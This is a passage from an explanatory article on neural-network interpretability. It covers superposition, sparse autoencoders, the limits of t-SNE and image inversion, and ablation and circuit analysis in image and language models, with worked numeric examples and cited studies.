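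The method can't find a form that is missing from the photographs, and it returns ten clusters whether the unit responds to ten forms or one. For a class output, the photographs are chosen by class label, so the unit may not respond strongly to every cluster. The network classified some of the finished "grocery store" pictures more confidently as "custard apple" or "fig" than as "grocery store". Nguyen and colleagues take this as a sign that the method finds real variety, since many training photographs labelled "grocery store" show little except fruit.

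If a unit responds to more than one form of grocery store, several pictures show what it detects better than a single picture does. Its activation is still easy to interpret, because a high value means "grocery store" whichever form is in the image.

### Phones and rulers

Some units are polysemantic, which means they respond strongly to several unrelated things. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) shows one in CLIP, a network that handles images and captions. The images that activate this unit most range from images of cellphones to images of rulers.

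Whether things are unrelated can be a matter of judgment. Phones and rulers, for example, both have long straight edges. Nguyen and colleagues mention a unit that responds to both human and lion faces, which one person might see as two different things and another might group together as "faces".

Clustering could separate the phones from the rulers and produce a picture of each. But someone who knew only that the unit was active on a new photograph still couldn't tell whether the photograph showed a phone or a ruler.

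### Three features in two units

One explanation for polysemantic units is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has units by giving them overlapping directions. A feature here is a property of the image, such as fur or a curve. Suppose a layer has two units and stores three features:

| Feature at full strength | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fur | 1 | 0 |
| Wheels | 0 | 1 |
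| Text | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Suppose also that an image contains only one of these features, at a strength between 0 and 1. The first unit reaches 1 for fur but at most 0.7 for text, so its picture shows fur. The second unit's picture shows wheels. Text appears in neither, and a person who saw both pictures would probably conclude that the layer doesn't detect it. (If the search could draw fur and text in the same image, the first unit would reach 1.7, and its picture would be a mixture.)

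An activation of 0.7 on the first unit is ambiguous, because it could come from fur at a strength of 0.7 or from text at full strength. The second unit distinguishes the two, since it gives 0 for fur and 0.7 for text. The layer therefore contains the information, but no single unit does. To picture text, an analyst could maximise 0.7 × unit 1 + 0.7 × unit 2, but would have to know to try that combination. Text raises this sum to 0.98, while fur or wheels alone raise it only to 0.7.

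The arrangement breaks down when features occur together. Fur and wheels, both present at a strength of 0.7, produce the same two activations as text. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), superposition therefore works only if few features are active on any one input and the network can tolerate some interference between them. Rare features are natural candidates for sharing, while frequent or safety-critical ones may need directions with less interference.

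### The toy models

Researchers had speculated about superposition for some time when Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed it happening in small networks. Their network receives a list *x* of feature strengths, compresses it into a shorter list *h*, and tries to recover the original:

*h* = *Wx*

*x*′ = max(0, *W*ᵀ*h* + *b*)

Each column of the matrix *W* is the direction that represents one feature in the network. Training minimizes Σ *I*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ)², where *I*ᵢ is the importance of feature *i*. Elhage and colleagues generated the data themselves, so they could control how often each feature was present.

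With five features and room for only two numbers, the result depended on how rare the features were:

| How often each feature is absent | What the network stores |
|---|---|
| Never | The two most important features, at right angles |
| 80% of the time | The four most important, as two pairs of opposite directions |
| 90% of the time | All five, arranged as a pentagon |

A network can store two features as opposite directions of a single number, *h* = *x*₁ − *x*₂, and recover them as max(0, *h*) and max(0, −*h*). If only one feature is present, the network recovers both values exactly. If both are fully present, *h* is 0 and the network recovers 0 for both.

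Suppose that each feature is either absent or fully present, independently and with probability *p*. Sharing the number then gives an average squared error of 2*p*², while storing one feature and always guessing *p* for the other gives *p*(1 − *p*). Sharing is much better for features that are present 10% of the time (0.02 against 0.09) but worse for features that are present half the time (0.50 against 0.25). It is the better choice when *p* is below 1/3. Elhage and colleagues also found sharp transitions between dropping a feature, storing it in superposition and giving it a dimension of its own.

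The step that replaces negative numbers with zero is essential. Without it, the network would recover −1 for the second feature whenever the first was fully present. A purely linear network never gains from storing more features than it has dimensions.

Elhage and colleagues write that it's "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Finding a polysemantic unit in a real network also doesn't prove that superposition caused it. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) points out that units can become polysemantic incidentally, and that even a network with random weights may have polysemantic units.

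### Learning a dictionary of directions

If the features lie along unknown directions, a program has to find them. A sparse autoencoder tries to do this by rewriting each list of activations *h* as a sum of a few entries from a dictionary:

*z* = max(0, *Eh* + *c*)

*ĥ* = *Dz* + *b*

The encoder, *E* with its offsets *c*, calculates how strongly each entry is active. Each column of *D* is a dictionary entry, which is a direction in the layer, and *ĥ* is the reconstruction. Training adjusts all of these to minimize

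‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ Σ *z*ₖ

The first term penalizes reconstruction errors. The second, the sparsity term, penalizes the total strength of the active entries. Some versions instead keep only a fixed number of the strongest entries and set the rest to zero. The analyst chooses λ (or that number) and the size of the dictionary, which usually has several times as many entries as the layer has units.

In the two-unit example, the dictionary should contain fur, wheels and text. It can represent the activations (0.7, 0.7) as "text at 1", with a penalty of λ, or as "fur at 0.7 and wheels at 0.7", with a penalty of 1.4λ. Both reconstructions are exact, so they differ only in the sparsity penalty, which is lower for text. Choosing text is a mistake when fur and wheels actually occur together, but that rarely happens if features are sparse.

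An encoder that does this, with *u*₁ and *u*₂ as the two units' activations, is

fur = max(0, *u*₁ − *u*₂)

wheels = max(0, *u*₂ − *u*₁)

text = max(0, 2.5*u*₁ + 2.5*u*₂ − 2.5)

It gives the right answer for each feature at full strength and recognizes fur at 0.7. But text at half strength produces the activations (0.35, 0.35), and all three entries are then zero. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that older dictionary methods usually search for the best combination of entries separately for each input. Such a search could find the faint text, but it takes too much computation for modern language models. A trained encoder is much faster because it computes its answer in one step.

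To picture an entry, the analyst runs activation maximisation as before, but with *z*ₖ in place of the unit's activation.

### Curve detectors that no unit showed

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on five early layers of Inception V1, using dictionaries with two to eight times as many entries as the layer had units. Earlier researchers had found a family of curve-detecting units in this network, each responding most strongly to a different orientation, but no unit covered certain orientations. Gorton tested the dictionary entries on artificial curves of many orientations and radii. Some entries closely matched the known units, and others responded to several of the missing orientations. Someone who had looked only at pictures of units would have wrongly expected the layer to miss those curves.

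The dictionary also split some polysemantic units. One unit that responded to curves in two very different orientations separated mainly into three entries, one for each orientation and one that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third entry was a failure of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with larger sparsity penalties. As the penalty rose, the third entry's highest activation fell and those of the other two grew. Another unit, which responded to boundaries with fur on one side, appeared to separate into a general boundary detector and one specifically for fur.

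These are selected examples, and Gorton calls the paper a very early report and says it isn't a systematic defense of the trend. In two of the five layers, the autoencoders covered only one of the layer's parallel branches. When Gorton later trained autoencoders on whole layers, many features were spread across branches, so the original dictionaries must have missed some.

Dictionaries have also separated features in a network trained on microscope images. In *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images*, Park, Kang and colleagues (2026) studied a network that tells healthy neurons from neurons with mutations that cause Parkinson's disease. Some of its units responded to both mitochondria and lysosomes, two different cell structures. The dictionary entries were more specific, and pictures made by activation maximisation showed recognizable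 arrangements, such as mitochondria and lysosomes clustered around the nucleus. That arrangement still contains both structures, but it may be a meaningful pattern of its own.

### Are entries easier to understand than units?

The CLIP paper compares units with dictionary entries. It scores each one by the similarity of the images that activate it, giving more weight to images that activate it strongly. In each of five layers, the best unit scored only 0.01. The best entry scored between 0.57 and 0.86 when the dictionary was the same size as the layer, and reached 1.00 in the largest dictionaries.

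The measure probably exaggerates this difference. It rescales each unit's activations so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1. CLIP's units in these layers take values on both sides of zero, so a typical image probably lands somewhere in the middle. If a unit gave 1 to ten pictures of parrots and 0.5 to 990 unrelated images, the pairs of parrots would have only about 0.04% of the total weight, and the unit would score low even though its top images all showed parrots. An entry that gave 1 to the same parrots and 0 to the unrelated images would score high. Comparing only the best unit with the best entry is also weak evidence about typical ones.

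The paper checked its score against people's judgments. Across 1,000 questions, 71 people picked which of two sets of images was more focused on one thing, and they agreed with the score 79% of the time. But seeing that images are alike is easier than predicting which new images will activate an entry.

Participants in Colin and colleagues' experiment had to predict where a dictionary entry would be active in a new photograph, and they did well. But they saw only dictionary entries, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have done worse with single units.

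Two studies from 2026 show how hard it is to measure whether entries are interpretable. In one, *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, June 2026), the researchers compared entries with labels that people had given to images, such as "striped belly" for a bird. They then used pairs of artificial images that differed in a single property. If the entries matched to "striped belly" really represent it, they should switch on when the belly changes from plain to striped. Of the measures they tried, only their own two reliably distinguished trained autoencoders from untrained ones with random weights. Larger dictionaries matched the labels better but could respond less correctly to the changed images, so Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate sizes.

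A large dictionary can go wrong by splitting one feature among several entries. For example, one entry might respond to stripes and another to the belly region. A general entry can also fail to respond to cases that more specialized entries cover. An entry whose picture shows a dog, for instance, might not respond to dalmatians because another entry does.

In September 2026, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues ran a test close to forward simulation, with a language model in place of the person, in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. They trained three types of autoencoder on three vision networks and three sets of images, for 27 combinations. For each entry they tested, a program divided images into 16 patches and described each patch in words. The language model received the descriptions and the entry's activations for five images and proposed what the entry detected. It then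 used that explanation to predict the activations in ten other images, five that strongly activated the entry and five random ones. An entry's score is the correlation between predicted and real activations.

| Type of autoencoder | Share of entries active | Variance reproduced | Average prediction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 50% | 93–99% | 0.15–0.35 |
| Fixed number of entries (TopK) | 20% | 90–99% | 0.02–0.16 |
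| Entries chosen one at a time (matching pursuit) | 0.8% | 89–99% | 0.28–0.43 |

All the autoencoders reproduced the activations well, but the predictions were poor. Even a correlation of 0.43 accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in activation. So good reconstruction isn't evidence that people can understand the entries. Other common measures of quality mostly didn't correlate with this score or with one another.

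The low scores may not be due to the entries alone. The standard autoencoders used about half of their entries at once, so they were hardly sparse, and the type with by far the fewest active entries had the best scores overall. The descriptions also lose visual detail, and Chiaburu and colleagues accept that this could lower the scores. In a survey of 16 people, the language model's scores for individual images correlated with people's at 0.62, but the survey covered only 14 images and two entries, and the margin of error runs from 0.13 to 0.87. On those two entries, which detected branches and water, the language model predicted better than people did on average. The study didn't run the same test on units, so the low scores don't show that entries are no better than units.

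### The entries that matter most

An average over a dictionary can hide problems in the entries that supply the most activation. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) examined more than 600 sparse autoencoders trained on language models. They ranked entries by dominance, the average share of the total activation that an entry supplies. Even in dictionaries with thousands of entries, the ten most frequently active supplied a median of 7.8% of the total activation.

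For each entry Zhang and Wang sampled, a language model wrote an explanation from examples. A model then used the explanation to rank three new passages by how strongly they activated the entry. Guessing would give the exact order one time in six. The most dominant quarter of entries scored 61.8%, and the others 64.1%. The gap is small, and it was not significant for two of the seven types of autoencoder, but Zhang and Wang had expected dominant entries to be the clearest. An entry that responds to two unrelated things is polysemantic, just as a unit can be.

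Dominant entries were also more often near-duplicates. Zhang and Wang counted two entries as redundant if their directions had a cosine of at least 0.7 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). At the median, entries in the most dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average entry. In one dictionary, an entry that responded to "the" and another that responded to possessive words such as "whose" had a cosine of 0.74. One was active 316 times and the other 57 times, but they were active together only seven times. Zhang and Wang call this sharding. The network may have a single feature that the dictionary has divided by context.

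If the same happens in image networks, a picture of one entry would show a feature in only one of its settings, and an analyst would need several pictures to see the whole feature. Zhang and Wang's results don't establish that this happens in image networks, and Zhang and Wang compare entries with one another rather than with units. Chiaburu and colleagues call the wider evidence inconclusive on whether entries are more interpretable than units.

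### What the dictionary leaves out

Whatever part of the activations a dictionary fails to reconstruct doesn't appear in the picture of any entry. Park and colleagues measured this part for dictionaries with 4,096 entries:

| Sparsity penalty λ | Entries active at a time | Variance left out |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 13.2 | 24% |
| 800 | 7.6 | 40% |
| 3,200 | 2.9 | 72% |

A larger penalty makes each list of active entries shorter but leaves more of the layer unexplained. Park and colleagues used the largest penalty when they interpreted the entries, so their pictures come from a dictionary that leaves out almost three quarters of the variance. A simple classifier identified the type of neuron in 88.2% of cases from the dictionary's output and 90.3% from the original activations. The missing variance therefore mattered little for that task, though it could matter for another.

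Picturing an entry has the same limits as picturing a unit, because two entries can share a maximum and differ elsewhere, as *x* and *x*⁵⁰ do. Gorton therefore used pictures and the strongest examples, but also sampled photographs at random from ten equal intervals between zero and each entry's highest activation.

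## Do pictures of a layer show what the network uses?

An analyst can picture a layer's whole representation at once instead of one unit or dictionary entry at a time. One way is to test how much of an image they can rebuild from the layer's activations alone.

### Rebuilding the image

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, ran a photograph *x*₀ through a network, kept one layer's activations, and searched for an image that would produce them again. If Φ(*x*) is the layer's list of activations for an image *x*, the search minimizes

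‖Φ(*x*) − Φ(*x*₀)‖² / ‖Φ(*x*₀)‖² + λ*R*(*x*)

where *R* penalizes extreme pixel values and roughness. The search works like activation maximisation, but its target is the whole layer's response to one photograph. If the rebuilt image gets something wrong, the layer may not have preserved it.

They tried this on a version of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. Images rebuilt from the convolutional layers looked like the original photograph, though they were fuzzier for deeper layers. The last few layers preserved parts of objects but not their arrangement, so a photograph of a flamingo came back as several flamingos, or pieces of them, in different places and sizes. The network's activations for these images were almost the same as for the original. With a much weaker penalty, the search still matched the activations closely, but the images barely resembled anything natural. As with feature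 visualisations, some of what a person sees comes from the constraint placed on the image.

In *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015) trained a second network to turn activations back into pixels. Training minimized the squared error, so the ideal output is the average of all natural images that produce those activations. If half of those images showed a red car and half showed the same car in blue, the output would be a purple car. Their reconstructions kept color and rough position even from AlexNet's final layer, while Mahendran and Vedaldi's reconstructions had lost both.

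A trained network can pick up faint traces that a direct search misses, but it can also add things that the activations don't contain. When Dosovitskiy and Brox gave such a network descriptions computed from grayscale images, it often colored the sky and grass correctly, because it had learned their usual colors. They also changed a red apple to green or blue, and a network could still recover the color from the final layer. This is more convincing evidence that the layer contains color information, because a network that only filled in usual colors would be unlikely to make an apple blue.

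### Maps of many images

A projection shows thousands of images at once. Each image's activations are a point in a space with one dimension per unit, and a program draws all the points on a flat map. The best-known method is t-SNE, which van der Maaten and Hinton introduced in 2008. It first calculates how strongly image *i* counts image *j* as a neighbor:

*p*(*j*|*i*) = e^(−‖*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ e^(−‖*x*ᵢ − *x*ₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²)

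The sum covers every image except *i*. The program chooses each σᵢ so that every image has about the same effective number of neighbors, a setting called the perplexity. It then combines the two directions into one number *p*ᵢⱼ for each pair. On the map, where image *i* is at *y*ᵢ, the corresponding number *q*ᵢⱼ is proportional to 1 / (1 + ‖*y*ᵢ − *y*ⱼ‖²). The program moves the points to minimize

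Σ *p*ᵢⱼ log(*p*ᵢⱼ / *q*ᵢⱼ)

Drawing close neighbors far apart adds a lot to this sum, so t-SNE mostly preserves which images are near each other. The sum puts much less weight on preserving distances. UMAP, a newer method, also works from neighbors, pulling them together on the map and pushing other pairs apart.

Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016), in *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, ran t-SNE on simple data whose structure they knew:

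| Data | t-SNE map |
|---|---|
| Two clusters, one 10 times as spread out as the other | Both look about the same size |
| Three clusters of 50 points, one pair 5 times as far apart as another | Equally far apart at low perplexities, about right at 50 |
| The same with 200 points per cluster | Wrong at every perplexity they tried |
| 500 random points in 100 dimensions | Distinct clumps at a perplexity of 2 |

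The first result follows from the formula. If one cluster is 10 times as spread out as another, the program makes σᵢ 10 times as large there, so the two factors of 10 cancel and *p*(*j*|*i*) is the same in both clusters. Someone who saw such a map of a layer might wrongly conclude that the layer's outputs vary about as much among dogs as among cats.

A t-SNE map can also exaggerate how separate the clusters are. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, show that adding the same constant to every squared distance leaves the map unchanged, because it multiplies the top and bottom of t-SNE's formula by the same factor. Suppose images of the same class are 1 apart and images of different classes are 3 apart. Adding 100 to the squared distances changes these to about 10.05 and 10.44. Images of different classes are now only 4% farther apart than images of the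 same class, but t-SNE can draw exactly the same map. Bergam and colleagues prove that for any clustered data set, there are others that can produce the same map, even with arbitrarily weak separation between clusters. They also built one for real data on 2,638 cells, and its map was almost indistinguishable from the original's.

Ignoring a constant in the squared distances can also reveal clusters that noise has obscured, because random noise in many dimensions adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance. Adding a constant doesn't change the order of each point's neighbors. *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization* (2018) proves that t-SNE shows clusters if they are separated well enough. But *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data* (2021) finds that real data often violate the conditions of such proofs, and gives examples of clear clusters that t-SNE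 fails to show at any perplexity.

Even one extra point can hide clusters on a t-SNE map. Bergam and colleagues placed a point in the middle of 400 others that formed two clusters in 2,000 dimensions. It became the nearest neighbor of most of them, and the clusters disappeared from the map. t-SNE can also hide outliers. In a sample of 5,050 financial records, it mixed the 50 fraudulent ones in with the rest, while principal component analysis, an older method that keeps the directions in which data vary most, mostly kept them apart. An analyst looking for images that a network treats as unusual could therefore miss them on a t-SNE map. Preliminary experiments suggest similar problems with UMAP.

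Carter and colleagues combined projections with feature visualisation in *Activation Atlas* (2019). They ran a million photographs through Inception V1, took the activations at one position in each, and projected them onto a plane. They divided the plane into a grid, averaged the activations in each cell, and searched for an image whose activations pointed in the same direction as the average. The atlas shows combinations of units that occur together, which pictures of single units leave out. But its layout has the same distortions as other projections, and an average can blend activations that never occur together.

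One atlas suggested that the network used noodles to tell woks from frying pans. When Carter and colleagues added noodles to pictures of frying pans, the network often labelled the pictures "wok". This test was needed to show that noodles affected the label, because the atlas alone could only suggest it.

### Present but unused

All these pictures can show that a layer contains some information without showing that later layers use it. The seven-weight tennis network is small enough to check. Its two middle units have these activations:

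| Day | *u*₁, *u*₂ in weak wind | *u*₁, *u*₂ in strong wind | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humid, not overcast | 2, 0 | 3, 1 | No play |
| Humid, overcast | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | Play |
| Not humid, not overcast | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | Play |
| Not humid, overcast | 0, 1 | 0, 2 | Play |

Only the pair (1, 1) occurs twice, so in the other six cases someone who saw the two activations could tell exactly how strong the wind was. A reconstruction would therefore usually show the wind correctly, and a map could separate calm days from windy ones, even though the wind never changes the prediction.

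AlexNet's apple is a similar case. Dosovitskiy and Brox found that most of the information about the image was in the small scores of classes outside the top five. The network's answer is the class with the highest score, so those small scores could change considerably without affecting it. The color could still have influenced the answer by helping to determine which class came first. Dosovitskiy and Brox note that color can matter a great deal for classification, but the reconstruction alone doesn't show whether it did here.

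Researchers have often tested what a layer contains with probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a property from the layer's activations. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, this work produced a rich catalogue of what layers contain between 2016 and 2019, but its implications still need careful thought. For example, a probe could read the wind from the tennis network in most cases, but that doesn't show that the network uses the wind. To find out what a network uses, an analyst has to change something inside it or trace how its weights combine the information.

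### Removing units

The simplest change is ablation, which means fixing a unit's activation at a constant, usually zero, and measuring how much worse the network does. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, used it to test whether units that respond mainly to one class are especially important. They measured each unit's class selectivity as

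selectivity = (*m* − *r*) / (*m* + *r*)

where *m* is its average activation for its strongest class and *r* its average for all other classes. A unit that averages 0.9 for cats and 0.1 for everything else scores 0.8.

Morcos and colleagues removed units from three networks, which classified handwritten digits, small photographs and ImageNet photographs, and recorded the change in loss on new images. Selective units mattered no more than others. In the digit network, the correlation between selectivity and importance was 0.095. In the network for small photographs it was −0.428, so removing selective units tended to do less damage than removing others, though this was mostly due to the early layers. They concluded that studying highly selective units, or searching for the input that activates a unit most, might be misleading.

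The result doesn't apply to every kind of unit that people make pictures of. A curve detector responds to curves in images of many classes, so its class selectivity is low even if it detects only curves. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure selectivity for such features.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that an average over all classes hides what a unit does. They studied a version of AlexNet trained to recognize 365 kinds of place. One unit's natural exemplars showed beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. A drop of 23 points in one class out of 365 lowers the average by 0.06 points. For more than half the units in the last convolutional layer, removing that unit alone lowered accuracy by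 over 10 points in at least one class. Removing a more selective unit tended to cause a larger drop in its worst-affected class.

Picking the worst of 365 classes exaggerates the damage somewhat, because a few large drops will occur by chance. But chance would produce equally large gains, and the gains were slight. The classes that lost the most accuracy also matched the pictures. For example, removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on waterfalls, fountains and hot springs. Both results can therefore be correct. A person can't tell much about a unit's overall importance from a picture of beds, but the picture can help them predict which kinds of image the network will get wrong without that unit.

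Ablation can't show whether a network had to learn selective units. Leavitt and Morcos tested this in *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) by rewarding or penalizing class selectivity during training. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) summarizes their finding that networks don't need to learn class selectivity and that learning it sometimes makes them worse. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) adds that selectivity seems to matter during the first passes through the training data. Perhaps selective units help a network get started and become dispensable later. These experiments test what networks need in general, though, and a particular network can still depend on the selective units it has.

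### Reading the weights between units

Ablation shows that a unit matters but not how the network computes its activation or uses it. To learn how, researchers look for circuits, groups of units whose connecting weights carry out a recognizable calculation.

Suppose a unit detects arches (∩) by combining line detectors at three positions. The invented weights are:

| Position | Rising line | Flat line | Falling line |
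|---|---|---|---|
| Left | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Middle | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Right | −1 | 0 | +1 |

An arch rises on the left, is flat in the middle and falls on the right, so the unit's activation is 3. A flat line gives 1. A bowl (∪) gives −1 + 1 − 1 = −1, which the unit turns into 0. A feature visualisation would show only the arch, but someone who knows the weights can also predict the response to a flat line, a bowl or half an arch without running the network.

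The best-known real example is the family of curve detectors in Inception V1. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata and colleagues found that these units combine earlier detectors of lines and simpler curves in much the same way as one another. Lines that follow the curve raise a unit's activation, and lines that cut across the curve or bend the other way lower it. They then set the weights of a small network by hand to follow this pattern, and its units responded to curves much as the learned ones did. The pictures had suggested that the units detect curves. The hand-built copy was evidence about how they do it, because it would probably have failed if the researchers had misunderstood the calculation.

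However, this circuit is unusually tidy. Weights are much harder to interpret when they connect polysemantic units, because a single weight then carries several features. Even for curves, Gorton later found dictionary entries for orientations that no single unit covered.

### Editing a feature

An analyst can also strengthen or weaken a feature, rather than remove a unit, and see how the output changes. Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, trained a sparse autoencoder on the last layer before the output of a ResNet-18 network fine-tuned to recognize ten classes of object, then used activation maximisation and heatmaps to find out what the features represented. The picture for one feature showed the dimpled texture of golf balls.

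He then edited the weights that connect this layer to the output. If |*c*ⱼ| is the size of unit *j*'s part in a feature's direction, each of that unit's weights becomes

new *w* = *w* · max(0, 1 ± α|*c*ⱼ|)

where plus strengthens the feature, minus weakens it, and α sets by how much. If two units have |*c*ⱼ| of 0.8 and 0.1, weakening the feature with α = 1 multiplies the first unit's weights by 0.2 and the second's by 0.9.

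The original network classified a picture containing a church and a golf ball as "church". Weakening the church feature changed the classification to "golf ball", and so did strengthening the golf-ball feature. On the test set, weakening the church feature reduced accuracy on churches to nearly zero and had little effect on the other classes.

Another feature better illustrates the difference between presence and use. Its strongest images showed towers, both on churches and on old, column-shaped petrol pumps. Weakening the feature lowered accuracy for petrol pumps but left churches largely unaffected, probably because the network can also recognize churches by other features, such as stained glass. It also slightly raised accuracy for chain saws. A person who saw only the images might have expected the network to need the feature for both churches and petrol pumps, and would have had no reason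 to expect an effect on chain saws.

The experiment has some limits as a test of what the network uses. Only one step of arithmetic separates the edited layer from the answer, so a feature's effect is much easier to trace there than in an early layer. The formula also weakens everything the affected units contribute, including their part in other features, so it doesn't isolate one feature as cleanly as its name suggests. The side effects were larger on a data set with 100 classes, where more classes share features. Flovik got similar results when he suppressed a class by changing the activations instead of the weights, so the effect is less likely to depend on his formula.

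### Backups and untested inputs

A unit that seems unimportant when removed may have a backup, like the clinic's two identical fever columns. *Selectivity considered harmful* gives this redundancy as one reason that results from removing single units can mislead. Zhou and colleagues therefore also removed several units one after another, each time choosing the one whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Removing five lowered that accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random units made almost no difference.

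Backup components can also become active only after others are removed. In 2023, Wang and colleagues described a circuit in GPT-2 small, an early language model, that completes sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. When they disabled the components that supply the right name, others that had contributed little partly replaced them. The drop in performance therefore understated how much the intact network relied on the disabled components.

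The result also depends on what replaces the unit's activation. Morcos and colleagues found that fixing activations at their average did more damage than fixing them at zero. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found that removing part of a layer even improved performance on some classes. Every ablation creates a slightly different network, so the analyst has to infer what the original was doing from how the altered one behaves.

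A circuit may also hold only for the inputs someone tested it on. If we remove the second unit from the tennis network, the score is *u*₁. The predictions stay the same on all four kinds of day with weak wind, so someone who tested only those days would conclude that the network doesn't use this unit. But on a humid, overcast day with strong wind, *u*₁ is 2, and removing the unit changes the prediction from "play" to "no play". The wind now affects the prediction, which it never did in the original network. Similarly, Wang and colleagues built their test sentences from templates, so their circuit may not describe how the model handles names in ordinary text.

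Researchers have since applied these methods to much larger models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that by mid-2024 they were extracting features from language models with billions of weights, and it cites 2025 work that traces circuits in such models. But its list of open problems still includes incompleteness, scale, and whether findings generalize to new inputs or survive deliberate attacks. It also includes whether methods developed for transformers, the design behind current language models, work on other kinds of network, which matters here because AlexNet, Inception V1 and ResNet-18 aren't transformers.
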